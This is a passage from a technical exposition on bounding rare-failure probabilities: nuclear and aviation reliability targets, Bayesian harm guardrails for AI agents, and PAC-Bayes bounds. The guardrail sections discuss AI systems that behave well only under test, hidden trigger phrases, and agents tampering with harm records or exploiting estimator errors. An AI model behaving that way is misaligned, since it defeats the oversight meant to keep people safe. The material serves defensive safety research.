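The constrained prior gives a much lower bound because it adds 50,000 hours that this plant's pumps never ran. In the last row, the observed rate is 25 failures per 100,000 hours, but the bound is only 14.1. Under the constrained prior, the probability of five or more failures in 20,000 hours was only about 0.05%, so this plant's pumps may well differ from those in the industry data. The Bayesian update does not detect this problem by itself, so analysts need to check the prior against the data before accepting the bound.

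The effects of default priors can also add up across a plant, as happened with the uniform priors in the ten-component example. Jeffreys' priors would give a credible bound of about 0.003 in that example, still three times the confidence bound, because each prior adds half a failure. Industry data reduce this effect by replacing the vague priors with measured averages, provided the analyst can show that the averages apply.

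### The protection system at Sizewell B

Component records are less helpful for software that has never run in a plant. The protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, shuts the reactor down when conditions become dangerous. Because it only has to act when needed, its reliability target is a probability of failure per demand. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, give the required figure as 10⁻⁷ for Sizewell B and 10⁻⁹ for the protection system of a later design, the UK version of the European Pressurised Reactor.

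Testers would need about 30 million simulated demands without a failure to support a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand at 95% confidence, and about three billion to support 10⁻⁹. These counts assume that the simulated demands resemble real ones and that the testers would recognise a failure. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that faster and cheaper computers have made very large numbers of simulated demands feasible. But as the number of tests grows, the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment and the program that checks each response can be trusted.

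An alternative is to divide the target between two different systems. If one had a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ and the other 10⁻³, and their failures were independent, both would fail on one demand in ten million. Showing by test that the first system meets its figure would take only about 30,000 demands without a failure. However, independence is as hard to justify here as for redundant versions of a program.

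Littlewood and John Rushby studied a way to avoid part of this problem when the second system is so simple that it might have no faults at all. Both systems can fail together only if the first fails on that demand and the second is imperfect. Whether the second has a fault does not depend on which demand happens to arrive. If both numbers are known, the probability of joint failure is therefore at most

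P(first system fails on a demand) × P(second system has a fault).

If the first system's probability of failure is 10⁻⁴ and the assessor is 99.9% confident that the second has no faults, multiplying 10⁻⁴ by the remaining 0.1% doubt again gives 10⁻⁷. The assessor no longer has to assume that failures are independent, but must justify the 99.9%. Littlewood and Strigini see this as a reason to design such systems so that engineers can both prove them correct and test them.

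### One in a billion flight hours

Airworthiness rules for large aircraft require any failure condition that could be catastrophic to be "extremely improbable". In their guidance on compliance (AC 25.1309-1B and AMC 25.1309, respectively), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and European regulators interpret this phrase as an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. A low calculated probability is not enough if any single failure could cause the catastrophe.

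The 10⁻⁹ figure comes from old accident records. Serious accidents had occurred about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them resulted from failures of aircraft systems. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. The number a hundred was arbitrary, and an aircraft with a thousand such conditions, each just within its limit, could reach ten times the original total.

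For hardware, engineers can calculate the probability of failure from component failure rates, much as nuclear analysts do. For software, they follow DO-178C, an industry standard that aviation regulators accept. They assign each piece of software a level from A to E, depending on how serious the consequences of its failure could be. At level A, developers must trace requirements through to code and tests, have much of the checking done independently, and show that the tests thoroughly exercise the program's logic.

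Meeting DO-178C level A does not establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, quote the standard as saying that a software level does not imply a failure rate, and that safety engineers cannot use rates based on these levels as they would hardware failure rates. The standard also gives no guidance on predicting reliability from data about the development process, because confidence in the available methods was too low. A calculated figure of 10⁻⁹ for an aircraft system therefore normally covers hardware failures and depends on a separate judgment that the software is good enough.

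Other industries do accept statistical evidence for software. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related control systems, recommends statistical testing and includes an informative annex on software with a service record. At 95% confidence, its strictest level requires 300,000 demands without failure, or three billion failure-free hours for software that operates continuously. Running new flight-control software for that long is impractical, as Butler and Finelli showed.

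### Whether software has a failure rate

Daniels and Tudor defend aviation's refusal to assign software a failure rate. Hardware corrodes and wears out, but a program that fails in given circumstances will always fail if those circumstances recur exactly. They also argue that the usual statistical models wrongly assume the same probability of success on every run. For example, a program with a 16-bit counter might work 65,535 times and then fail on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. A program that mishandles 29 February, if started on 1 March 2016, would run correctly for 35,040 hours and then fail on 29 February 2020.

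These examples are good objections to counting consecutive hours as independent trials, but less convincing as objections to failure probabilities in general. If testers set the clock to 3,000 randomly chosen dates, they would have about an 87% chance of including a leap day, and they could choose the counter's starting value at random too. Butler and Finelli agree that software is either correct or incorrect, but point out that its inputs arrive unpredictably, which makes its failures unpredictable too. On this view, a failure rate is meaningful, even though nobody can measure one as low as 10⁻⁹ before the aircraft enters service.

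The harder problem is that testers cannot sample circumstances they have not thought of. Daniels and Tudor mention the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket, whose software failed because operating conditions had changed from Ariane 4. They also object to treating a million copies run for one hour each as equivalent to one copy run for a million hours, because the short runs might never reach a fault that takes two hours to appear. Both problems affect any claim based on testing, Bayesian or frequentist.

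Littlewood and Strigini reject the conclusion that aviation should do without probabilities. They had summarised DO-178B, the earlier version of the standard, as demanding a very low failure probability and then accepting a method that could not demonstrate it. Some engineers considered this a caricature. Others defended the standard by arguing that testing is infeasible, and that if nobody can demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, regulators are right not to require it to be demonstrated.

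They reply that regulators still need some reason to believe that the approved practices work. Engineers who think DO-178C is adequate and those who want stricter methods disagree about the probability that approved software will cause accidents. If the evidence supports only modest confidence, knowing this is useful in their view, because regulators could then decide openly whether to accept the risk, set a less demanding target for the first years of service, or refuse to allow the system.

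This argument is sound, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. Littlewood and Strigini complain that, after two decades of experience, engineers had collected little information on how well recommended practices work. For example, nobody had systematically recorded how often formally "proved" properties turned out to be false. Even users of IEC 61508 did not agree on what reliability they could infer from following its recommended practices.

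They also argue that good development practice, such as removing bugs and proving that certain faults are absent, provides evidence that the software might be perfect, rather than evidence that it fails at some particular low rate. Suppose that each of 1,000 aircraft flies 100,000 hours, for a total of 100 million hours. Software with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would have about a 90% chance of causing no failure in that time. Software with a 90% probability of having no dangerous faults would have at least the same chance.

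However, the two claims have different consequences when they are wrong. At a known rate of 10⁻⁹, two or more failures in the life of the fleet would be very unlikely. If the software belongs to the imperfect 10%, the claim does not limit how often it fails, and every aircraft has the same fault. The 90% is a confidence level, like 1 − δ, and 10⁻⁹ is a limit on the harm rate, like ε. Littlewood and Strigini criticise standards that link development practices directly to failure rates because those standards mix the two numbers.

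According to Daniels and Tudor, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) would not accept development practice alone as protection against a common fault that causes total loss of flight controls. EASA promoted *dissimilar software*, in which separate teams write different versions, but did not require it. The FAA disagreed, and in 2022 the two authorities were still trying to align their positions. A later analysis of Knight and Leveson's experiment supports EASA to some extent, since three versions with majority voting were on average five to nine times more reliable than one. But that improvement is far too small to close the gap between the failure rates that testing can demonstrate and 10⁻⁹, and using separate teams does not protect against an error in the requirements they all receive.

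### What field experience can correct

Regulators learn more once a product is in use, but what they learn depends on how often it is used and how often it fails.

| Field | Main evidence before approval | Who justifies the prior | What later experience can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Clinical trials, sometimes combined with earlier data | The manufacturer, in agreement with FDA | Harms that are more common in ordinary use than in the trial |
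| Nuclear components | Plant and industry failure records | The risk analyst, often starting from a default or industry prior | Equipment that fails more often than the industry average |
| Nuclear protection software | Engineering analysis and simulated demands | The assessor, if the argument uses a prior | Gross faults, but little about very low failure probabilities |
| Aircraft software | Compliance with a development process | Nobody has to state one | Faults that occur much more often than the target allows |

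For medical devices, FDA recommends using the trial's posterior as the prior for later monitoring. This is justified only if patients and doctors in ordinary practice are exchangeable with those in the trial. A device might do worse when less experienced surgeons implant it or when doctors use it for sicker patients. If the trial was reassuring and the manufacturer uses its posterior unchanged, the manufacturer could take longer to recognize that harm is more common in ordinary practice.

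A nuclear protection system provides much less information. If a reactor needed its protection system once a year and the system worked every time for 20 years, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability of failing when needed would still be 14%. Pumps and valves are easier to assess because many plants use similar ones and record their failures.

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates three million flight hours annually. Software that caused one catastrophic failure per million hours would cause an average of three in the first year, and regulators would ground the fleet or order changes. Ten years without such a failure would give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the target of 10⁻⁹. Reaching the target would take a thousand years without a failure, provided that the software and its operating conditions never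 changed. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after any software update unless the developer could show that the earlier hours still applied.

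## Harm bounds from a posterior over world models

A bound on an overall harm rate gives little information about the particular action an AI system is about to take. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies a *guardrail*, a program that estimates the probability of harm for each proposed action and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a limit.

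Bengio and colleagues derive the estimates from a posterior over *theories*, their term for world models. Each theory assigns probabilities to observations and gives a probability of harm in each context, such as the current situation together with a proposed action. They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If all members are equally credible, one can take the highest harm probability that any of them gives, which cannot be lower than the right member's. A vote would not be safe, because the right member might be in the minority. If some theories are more credible than others, the difficulty is to ignore the implausible ones without discarding the true one.

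### Independent observations

Suppose that the observations are i.i.d. draws from the true theory, that the set of theories is countable, and that no two theories predict the same distribution of observations. If the prior gives the true theory positive weight, a 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob implies that the true theory's posterior weight tends to 1. From some number N of observations onwards, the true theory therefore has more weight than any other.

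Bengio and colleagues use this to justify a simple rule. For each context, find the theory τ̃ that maximises

posterior(τ) × harm(τ),

and take its harm probability as the bound. Once the true theory τ* has the largest posterior weight,

posterior(τ*) × harm(τ̃) ≥ posterior(τ̃) × harm(τ̃) ≥ posterior(τ*) × harm(τ*).

The left inequality holds because τ* has the largest weight, and the right one because τ̃ maximises the product. Dividing by posterior(τ*) gives harm(τ̃) ≥ harm(τ*).

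The developer cannot tell when N has passed, because N depends on the true theory and on chance. Suppose the developer considers three theories, which give the system a constant harm rate of 0.0001 ("safe"), 0.001 ("middling") or 0.01 ("dangerous"), with prior weights of 90%, 9% and 1%. After 11 clean trials, the product rule selects the safe theory and gives a bound of 0.0001. If the middling theory is true, this bound is ten times too low, and the chance of 11 clean trials is 98.9%. Under the middling theory, the chance that the bound is too low falls to 20% after 3,000 trials and 1% after 10,000.

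The requirement that theories predict different observations also excludes the important case of a system that behaves well only during tests. Such a system produces the same test results as one that always behaves well, so no number of tests can distinguish the two theories.

### Dependent observations

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its observations are rarely i.i.d. In a second set of results, Bengio and colleagues let each theory be a distribution over whole sequences of observations. Several theories may make identical predictions, so the true theory may never hold most of the posterior weight, but its weight is unlikely to fall close to zero.

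The reason is the same as for the earlier confidence sequences. The true theory's prior weight divided by its posterior weight is a prior-posterior ratio, which never rises on average if the true theory generates the data. This still holds when observations depend on earlier ones, because each theory gives a probability for the next observation in light of all the previous ones. The inverse posterior weight of the true theory is therefore a supermartingale, and Ville's inequality gives

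P( posterior_t(τ*) ≥ δ × prior(τ*) at every time t ) ≥ 1 − δ.

In general, the factor δ cannot be improved. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the first observation has probability δ under the true theory but is certain under its only rival, and later observations do not distinguish the two. With δ = 0.05 and a prior weight of 1% on the true theory, this weight has a 5% chance of dropping to about 0.05% after the first observation and staying there.

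The guardrail uses this result to decide which theories to keep. It sorts them by posterior weight, largest first, and keeps each theory whose weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all those above it. Since the combined weight is at most 1, every theory with a posterior weight of at least α passes. The bound is the highest harm probability among the theories kept. If

α < δ × prior(τ*),

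then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always passes, and the bound holds at every time and in every context.

All these bounds hold at the same time whenever the true theory stays in the set. The guardrail can therefore compare a million possible actions without dividing δ among them, unlike the earlier developer who tested 20 versions and published the best result.

### A coverage guarantee from Bayesian tools

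The 1 − δ in this result is coverage over the data sets that the true theory could have generated, even though the guardrail computes the bound from a prior and a posterior. The guarantee holds even if the prior strongly favours a wrong theory, as long as the true theory has enough prior weight for the chosen α.

A credible bound from the same posterior can be too low much more often than the threshold rule's bound. In the three-theory example, the safe theory's posterior weight reaches 95% after 713 clean trials, and the 95% credible bound then falls to 0.0001. If the middling theory is true, 49% of data sets begin with 713 clean trials, and the credible bound is too low in all of them. The threshold rule with α just below 0.0005 keeps the middling theory until after about 5,880 clean trials. If the middling theory is true, a clean record that long has only a 0.3% chance of occurring.

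### When the prior weight of the truth is unknown

The condition on α depends on the prior weight of the true theory, and the developer does not know which theory is true. With the three theories in the example, the developer can use the smallest prior weight, 1%, which gives an α just below 0.0005. With infinitely many theories, there is no smallest weight, so no α is low enough for all of them.

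Even a finite list can require a tiny α. A common prior favours theories with short descriptions, and it gives a theory with a 1,000-bit description a weight of about 2^−1000, or 10^−301. If the developer added one such theory and lowered α to allow for it, the middling theory would stay in the set for about 770,000 clean trials.

A different threshold avoids this problem. Instead of comparing every posterior weight with the same α, the guardrail can keep each theory whose posterior weight is at least δ times its own prior weight. Kirschner and colleagues present this set as a known confidence sequence for the true theory. The harm bound is derived here and needs only one more step. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is in the set at all times, and whenever it is,

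harm(τ*) ≤ the highest harm(τ) among the theories kept.

The true theory must still have positive prior weight, but the developer no longer needs to know how much. The new bound is never higher than the threshold rule's bound with an α low enough for every theory, because any theory that passes the new test has a posterior weight above that α. In the example, the guardrail drops the middling theory after about 3,440 clean trials. The table shows every method's results for δ = 0.05 and α just below 0.0005.

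| Method | Result after 3,000 clean trials | Result after 5,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm over the posterior | 0.000106 | 0.000101 |
| 95% credible bound | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Theory with the largest posterior × harm | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Highest harm among theories that pass α | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Highest harm among theories with posterior ≥ δ × prior | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

The disadvantage of this ratio rule is that it keeps any theory that explains the data at least one twentieth as well as the average over the prior, however small the theory's prior weight. Suppose the developer adds a theory with a prior weight of one in a billion, under which the system behaves as the safe theory predicts for a million trials and then always causes harm. If the safe theory fits the first million trials well, the new theory fits them equally well, so the bound for the next trial is 1. The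 threshold rule with the same α as before would discard the new theory at once, but would then offer no guarantee if that theory were true.

### Averaging over theories

A guardrail could instead average the harm probability over the posterior, which gives the Bayesian probability of harm in the next case. If the prior is right, then across many worlds drawn from it, actions with an average of 0.0001 cause harm about once in 10,000 times. But the average can be much too low in a particular world. If the middling theory is true, the harm rate is 0.001, yet the average after 3,000 clean trials is 0.000106.

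The methods can give very different results, as in the earlier example of one hidden trigger phrase among a million. Suppose the developer starts from a uniform prior and has tested 1,000 phrases without harm. For any untested phrase, the average probability of harm is about one in a million. But the theory that this phrase is the trigger has a posterior weight of 1 in 999,000, slightly above its prior weight, so the ratio rule keeps the theory and gives a bound of 1. The product rule also gives a bound of 1, as does the threshold rule if α is low enough for the guarantee.

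A guardrail based on any of these rules would block every untested phrase, whereas one based on the average would allow them all unless its limit was below one in a million. Blocking nearly a million phrases is excessive if the trigger causes an offensive reply, but a developer might well prefer to allow only the tested phrases if it causes a catastrophe.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a small gambling problem whose posterior can be computed exactly. An agent repeatedly chooses one of 10 arms, each described by 10 yes-or-no features. A hidden list of 10 bits determines which features add to the reward. Each reward is the number of these features the chosen arm has, plus zero-mean random noise with standard deviation 1. Each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible lists is a separate theory, and all theories have the same prior weight.

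If a reward exceeds a fixed level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set this level at the expected value of the best arm's average reward, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. They chose this setup to imitate cases where profit conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail blocks every arm.

The experiment compared the product rule, the threshold rule and the posterior average over 10,000 episodes, with a "cheating" guardrail that used the true theory as a reference. With a strict limit on the probability of harm, the cheating guardrail allowed almost no deaths. When it permitted actions with up to a 10% probability of harm, the agent often died, even though every estimate was correct. Taking 25 actions that each have a 10% chance of causing an explosion gives about a 93% chance of at least one, so a limit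 on each action has to allow for how many actions will follow.

Averaging also prevented deaths under strict limits. Under looser limits the agent died often, and generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail.

The threshold rule's results depended strongly on α. When α was close to 1, the guardrail used few theories besides the most probable one and rarely blocked anything. The agent got more reward but died often, and under the 10% limit it eventually died so early that its reward fell. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked nearly every action, so the agent rarely died but got little reward. Intermediate values gave results similar to averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The product rule was about as cautious as the threshold rule with a small α, although its assumptions of i.i.d. data and distinct theories did not hold.

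The guarantee holds only at the cautious end of this range. Each theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so with δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Once α exceeds about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. The ratio rule would hardly help here, because under a uniform prior it also requires a posterior weight of about 0.00005.

In a separate test, the agent chose arms at random, with no guardrail and no deaths, while the researchers recorded how often the threshold rule's bound was at least as high as the true harm probability. For larger values of α, the bound held much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, a large α usually gave a bound that was too low. A high overall success rate is therefore poor evidence for a guardrail, which has to be right about the dangerous actions.

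### When no theory is true

In the bandit experiment, the true theory was always one of the 1,024. If the true theory is not among those considered, the posterior may never converge. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a prior divided equally between two wrong theories, one saying that the coin is biased towards heads and the other that it is equally biased towards tails. As the tosses continue, each theory's posterior weight comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often. If the two theories give different probabilities of harm, an estimate based on the more probable theory will keep changing.

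For i.i.d. data, the posterior more generally concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, which reflects how easily two distributions can be told apart from observations. If there is a single closest theory, the product rule eventually bounds the harm probability under that theory. But rare harms have little effect on relative entropy, so the closest theory could predict ordinary behaviour very well and still be badly wrong about harm.

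*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a 2026 follow-up by Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and others, still assumes that at least one theory is correct. It defends this assumption by allowing theories to use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length. Such a broad class is less likely to omit the truth, but a prior spread over so many theories may give the truth very little weight. Kirschner and colleagues can relax the assumption for some model classes, including convex ones, which contain every mixture of any two of their models.

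### Overcaution and mentors

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as the first open problem. Some simple theories fit even an arbitrarily large data set and still predict harm from harmless actions, as in the trigger-phrase example. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the agent a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) analyses a Bayesian agent that sometimes hands control to a mentor. Over the first T steps, the expected number of steps spent exploring under the mentor's control grows no faster than T^(2/3) log T. The agent hands over control for safety reasons in only a constant number of steps. The share of time under the mentor's control therefore tends to zero, though slowly. The ratio of T^(2/3) log T to T falls only by a factor of five between a thousand steps and a million.

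A mentor gives the agent safe experience that a guardrail alone cannot provide, but the prior must still give weight to the true environment. The safety theorem in *Golden Handcuffs* also depends on how large that weight is.

### Approximate posteriors

The theorems assume an oracle that returns the exact posterior and the harm probability under each theory. Nobody can compute these exactly for realistic world models, and building a good enough substitute for the oracle is probably harder than applying the rules.

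The ratio rule can tolerate some errors in the posterior. It keeps a theory if

P(data | theory) ≥ δ × the average of P(data | theory) over the prior.

The average is usually the hard part to compute. Kirschner and colleagues show that one can replace it with a lower bound from variational inference, a standard approximation method. A lower threshold can only add theories to the set, so the coverage is still at least 1 − δ and the harm bound remains valid, though it may be looser.

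The guardrail still needs the exact probability each theory assigns to the data, and it must search the set for the theory that predicts the most harm. If the search misses that theory, the bound may be too low. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that approximating the set for the threshold rule is much harder than approximating the posterior. They propose training neural networks for both the inference and the search. They would also like to use partial theories, much as people imagine what could go wrong without describing the whole world. How to correct for the networks' errors, which an agent might learn to exploit, remains an open problem.

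The 2026 follow-up uses a neural network to estimate the posterior average instead of searching for a cautious theory. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set amount compared with giving no answer. If the developer knows how far the network's estimates may be from the posterior, a stricter limit can allow for that error, but the follow-up gives no figure for it.

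This approach is easier to compute, but it no longer protects against harm when the true theory has little posterior weight. *Safety from Honesty* states that its safety result is relative to the posterior, and that whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards is a separate question. It also states that many individually acceptable answers could together cause too much harm, so developers must check or assume that the combined risk is low enough.

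The probability in its main theorem refers to something else again, the randomness of training. A dangerous predictor is one that would raise the risk of harm too much even with the guardrail in place. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and let C limit how much training can multiply that share. Then

P( training produces a dangerous predictor ) ≤ C × R.

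*Safety from Honesty* argues that both numbers should be small but concedes that neither can be computed directly in practice. Its example of why R might be tiny is a harm that requires 10,000 separate misjudgements by the predictor, each of which 1% of predictors would make. If the misjudgements were independent, the share of predictors that made all of them would be 10^−20,000. But one shared blind spot could cause all 10,000, and the share would then be closer to 1%. The theorem would still hold in that case, because it does not assume independence.

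### Tampering with harm records

Bengio and colleagues leave the construction of a process that supplies data about harm to future work, but they do consider what happens if an agent interferes with the records. Suppose two theories differ only in what the harm variable means. Under one theory it is 1 when harm occurs, and under the other it is 1 when someone records harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same observations, so no data can favour either. If the records become inaccurate, the data match what the theory about recorded harm predicts, and the theory about actual harm loses weight, perhaps dramatically.

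Bengio and colleagues propose preventing the first failure. With a small enough α, the guardrail is very likely to keep both theories while the records are accurate. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering. For the threshold rule, they show only that the probability of keeping both theories approaches 1 as α approaches 0.

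With probability at least 1 − δ, the ratio rule keeps both theories until the first failure, because their posterior weights change by the same factor until then and the rule therefore keeps either both or neither. This argument requires a prior that includes the theory about actual harm, and a theory that can recognise which actions would corrupt the records. If an attempt to corrupt the records succeeds, the guarantee covers only recorded harm from then on.

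## PAC and PAC-Bayes bounds

A developer who uses a set of test scenarios to choose a system cannot then treat the results as if the system had been fixed in advance. In the earlier example, the developer corrected for this by dividing δ among the 20 versions. PAC bounds apply the same correction to much larger sets of candidate *policies* (rules that determine what the system does in each situation), and PAC-Bayes bounds extend it to infinite sets.

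### The union bound over policies

Suppose the developer lists M policies before seeing the data. If a policy's harm rate is above ε, its probability of n clean trials is less than (1 − ε)^n. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, which is called the *union bound*. Therefore

P( some policy with a harm rate above ε has n clean trials ) ≤ M (1 − ε)^n.

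Setting the right side equal to δ gives

ε = 1 − (δ/M)^(1/n) ≈ ( ln M + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

With 10,000 clean trials and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.00099 for 1,000 policies and 0.0017 for a million. The policies can all be tested on the same scenarios because the union bound does not require their results to be independent of each other, but the scenarios must be i.i.d.

Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, uses Hoeffding's inequality to derive a similar result that also covers policies with some harm events. He attributes the ln M term to having to learn which of the M candidates is best, and the term adds little to the bound as long as ln M is small compared with n. He traces the name PAC to Leslie Valiant, who considered problems in which one candidate makes no errors. In such problems, the candidate with the best record is probably (with probability 1 − δ) approximately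 (to within ε) correct.

The developer does not have to divide δ equally. If policy h receives a share π(h) of δ, and the shares add up to 1, the bound for a policy with a clean record becomes

( ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

A policy given half of δ gets a bound of 0.00037, and one given a billionth of δ gets 0.0024. Giving larger shares to policies that are likely to do well therefore tightens their bounds, but the bounds hold even if the developer guesses badly.

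The union bound provides no way to choose which policies to list. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with functions on the numbers 0 to 18, using arithmetic modulo 19. Three observations fit both f(x) = x, from a class of 361 straight lines, and a cubic from another class of 361 functions. Class size enters the bound as ln 361, or about 5.9, for both classes. A small class prevents a large gap between observed and true error, but it may contain no good function.

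### The PAC-Bayes theorem

A neural network's parameters vary continuously, so there are infinitely many possible policies, and dividing δ equally among them would give each a share of zero. John Shawe-Taylor, Robert Williamson and David McAllester developed the first PAC-Bayes bounds in the late 1990s. These bounds apply to a distribution over policies rather than a single policy. The developer fixes a prior P before seeing the data, chooses a posterior Q afterwards, and draws a policy at random from Q.

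Let p(Q) be the average harm rate of policies drawn from Q, and p̂(Q) their average observed share of harm. In a common version of McAllester's bound, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

p(Q) ≤ p̂(Q) + √( ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / 2n ) for every Q.

Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, proves a tighter form for n of at least 8:

kl( p̂(Q) ‖ p(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln(2√n) ) / n for every Q,

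where kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far apart two harm rates are. The developer finds the largest p(Q) that satisfies the inequality. The square-root form is looser when harm is rare, for the same reason as Hoeffding's inequality.

KL(Q‖P) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over policies h drawn from Q. Maurer interprets it as the information gained in moving from P to Q. It is zero if Q equals P, and ln(1/m) if Q is P restricted to a set of policies with total prior probability m. For a posterior consisting of a single policy h, the divergence is therefore ln(1/P(h)), as in the union bound with unequal shares.

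The term ln(1/δ) is the usual one for a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Maurer reduced the remaining term from ln(2n) to ln(2√n) but did not know whether it could be removed. For 10,000 trials, the reduced term is 5.3, which is larger than the value of ln(1/δ) at 95% confidence, 3.0.

The proof has four steps.

1. For a single policy h fixed in advance, the average of exp( n × kl(p̂(h)‖p(h)) ) over possible samples is at most 2√n.
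2. Since P does not depend on the data, the same limit holds after averaging over policies drawn from P.
3. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the prior average for the actual sample is at most 2√n/δ.
4. For any Q, the average of n × kl(p̂(h)‖p(h)) over Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the prior average. Since kl is convex, the average over Q is at least n × kl(p̂(Q)‖p(Q)).

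The proof requires only that the prior be chosen without the data, so the developer need not believe it. The prior can be a Gaussian distribution centred on a network's random starting weights, for example. A poor prior increases KL(Q‖P) and loosens the bound, but the bound still holds. In contrast, the guardrails of the previous section required positive prior weight on the true theory.

The posterior does not have to follow Bayes' rule either. Step 3 limits the error before anyone chooses Q, so the developer can compare any number of posteriors and report the one with the lowest bound.

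The posterior Q must give weight only to policies that have weight under the prior P, because otherwise the divergence is infinite. *Integral Probability Metrics PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Amit, Moran and colleagues, 2022) avoids this restriction by using other measures of distance, but its bounds rely on additional assumptions, such as a limit on the complexity of the whole class of policies.

### Catoni's bound and the Gibbs posterior

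A version of the theorem by Olivier Catoni leads to a posterior that resembles a Bayesian one. For any number λ > 0 chosen before the data, with probability at least 1 − δ,

p(Q) ≤ p̂(Q) + λ/(8n) + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ for every Q.

To find the Q with the lowest bound, one minimises p̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ. Alquier shows that the solution is the *Gibbs posterior*

G(h) = P(h) × exp( −λ p̂(h) ) / Z,

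where Z makes the total 1. Substituting G into the definition of the divergence gives

p̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ = ( KL(Q‖G) − ln Z ) / λ.

Z does not depend on Q, and KL(Q‖G) is lowest, at zero, when Q equals G.

Bayes' rule has the same form. Suppose the loss in each trial is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gave to the outcome. Then exp(−λ × average loss) is the likelihood raised to the power λ/n. Setting λ = n gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior. A smaller λ gives a *tempered* posterior, which gives less weight to the data, much as FDA's power prior gives less weight to an old trial. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so Catoni's bound would apply only to a capped version. If the loss is instead 1 for a harm event and 0 otherwise, each harm event multiplies a policy's weight by exp(−λ/n).

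*How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two classifiers and 500 cases. One classifier makes no mistakes and the other is wrong half the time. The prior weights them equally. With λ = 100, each mistake multiplies a classifier's weight by 0.82. After 250 mistakes, the worse classifier has almost no weight, and Catoni's bound on the average error rate is 0.062 at δ = 0.05. The union bound over the two classifiers gives 0.0074 for the perfect one. Catoni's bound is much looser because it is based on Hoeffding's inequality.

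The developer cannot choose λ after seeing which value gives the lowest bound, but can divide δ among several values in advance.

### Ten thousand trials with no harm

Suppose the developer trains on 10,000 scenarios, every policy in the posterior has a clean record, and the divergence is 50. With δ = 0.05, ln(2√n/δ) is 8.3, so the square-root form gives

√( 58.3 / 20,000 ) = 0.054.

With no observed harm, kl(0‖p) equals −ln(1 − p), and Maurer's form gives

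1 − exp( −58.3 / 10,000 ) = 0.0058.

If the developer instead ran a single trained policy on 10,000 fresh scenarios without harm, the bound would be 0.0003, about 19 times lower.

The fresh test needs twice as much data in total, but the developer could match the PAC-Bayes bound by holding back only part of the original 10,000. The last column of the table shows how many clean held-out trials would match Maurer's bound.

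| Divergence KL(Q‖P) | Square-root form | Maurer's form | Clean held-out trials for the same bound as Maurer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.00083 | 3,612 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.0013 | 2,254 |
| 50 | 0.054 | 0.0058 | 514 |
| 500 | 0.16 | 0.050 | 59 |
| 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 6 |

With a divergence of 50, PAC-Bayes is worth using only if training on 9,486 scenarios instead of 10,000 would make the policy noticeably worse, which is unlikely for most systems. PAC-Bayes is more likely to be worth using when trials are scarce and expensive, or when the posterior stays very close to the prior. The developer can also use the bound as a training objective, adjusting Q to minimise it, and then test the result on fresh data.

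Divergences for neural networks can easily be much larger than 50. Alquier gives the formula for Gaussian distributions. Moving the centre of the distribution by ten standard deviations adds 50 to the divergence. Halving the standard deviation of every weight adds about 0.32 per weight, or about 318,000 for a network with a million weights. With 10,000 trials, the resulting bound is practically 1.

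Researchers often reduce the divergence by training the prior on part of the data and computing the bound on the rest. Picard-Weibel and colleagues re-examined fourteen published certificates for networks trained this way. In thirteen cases, stopping after training the prior and using the remaining data as an ordinary test set would have given a tighter bound. They conclude that PAC-Bayes appears in these experiments to be "an unduly complex way to get test bounds".

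### How much prior weight good policies need

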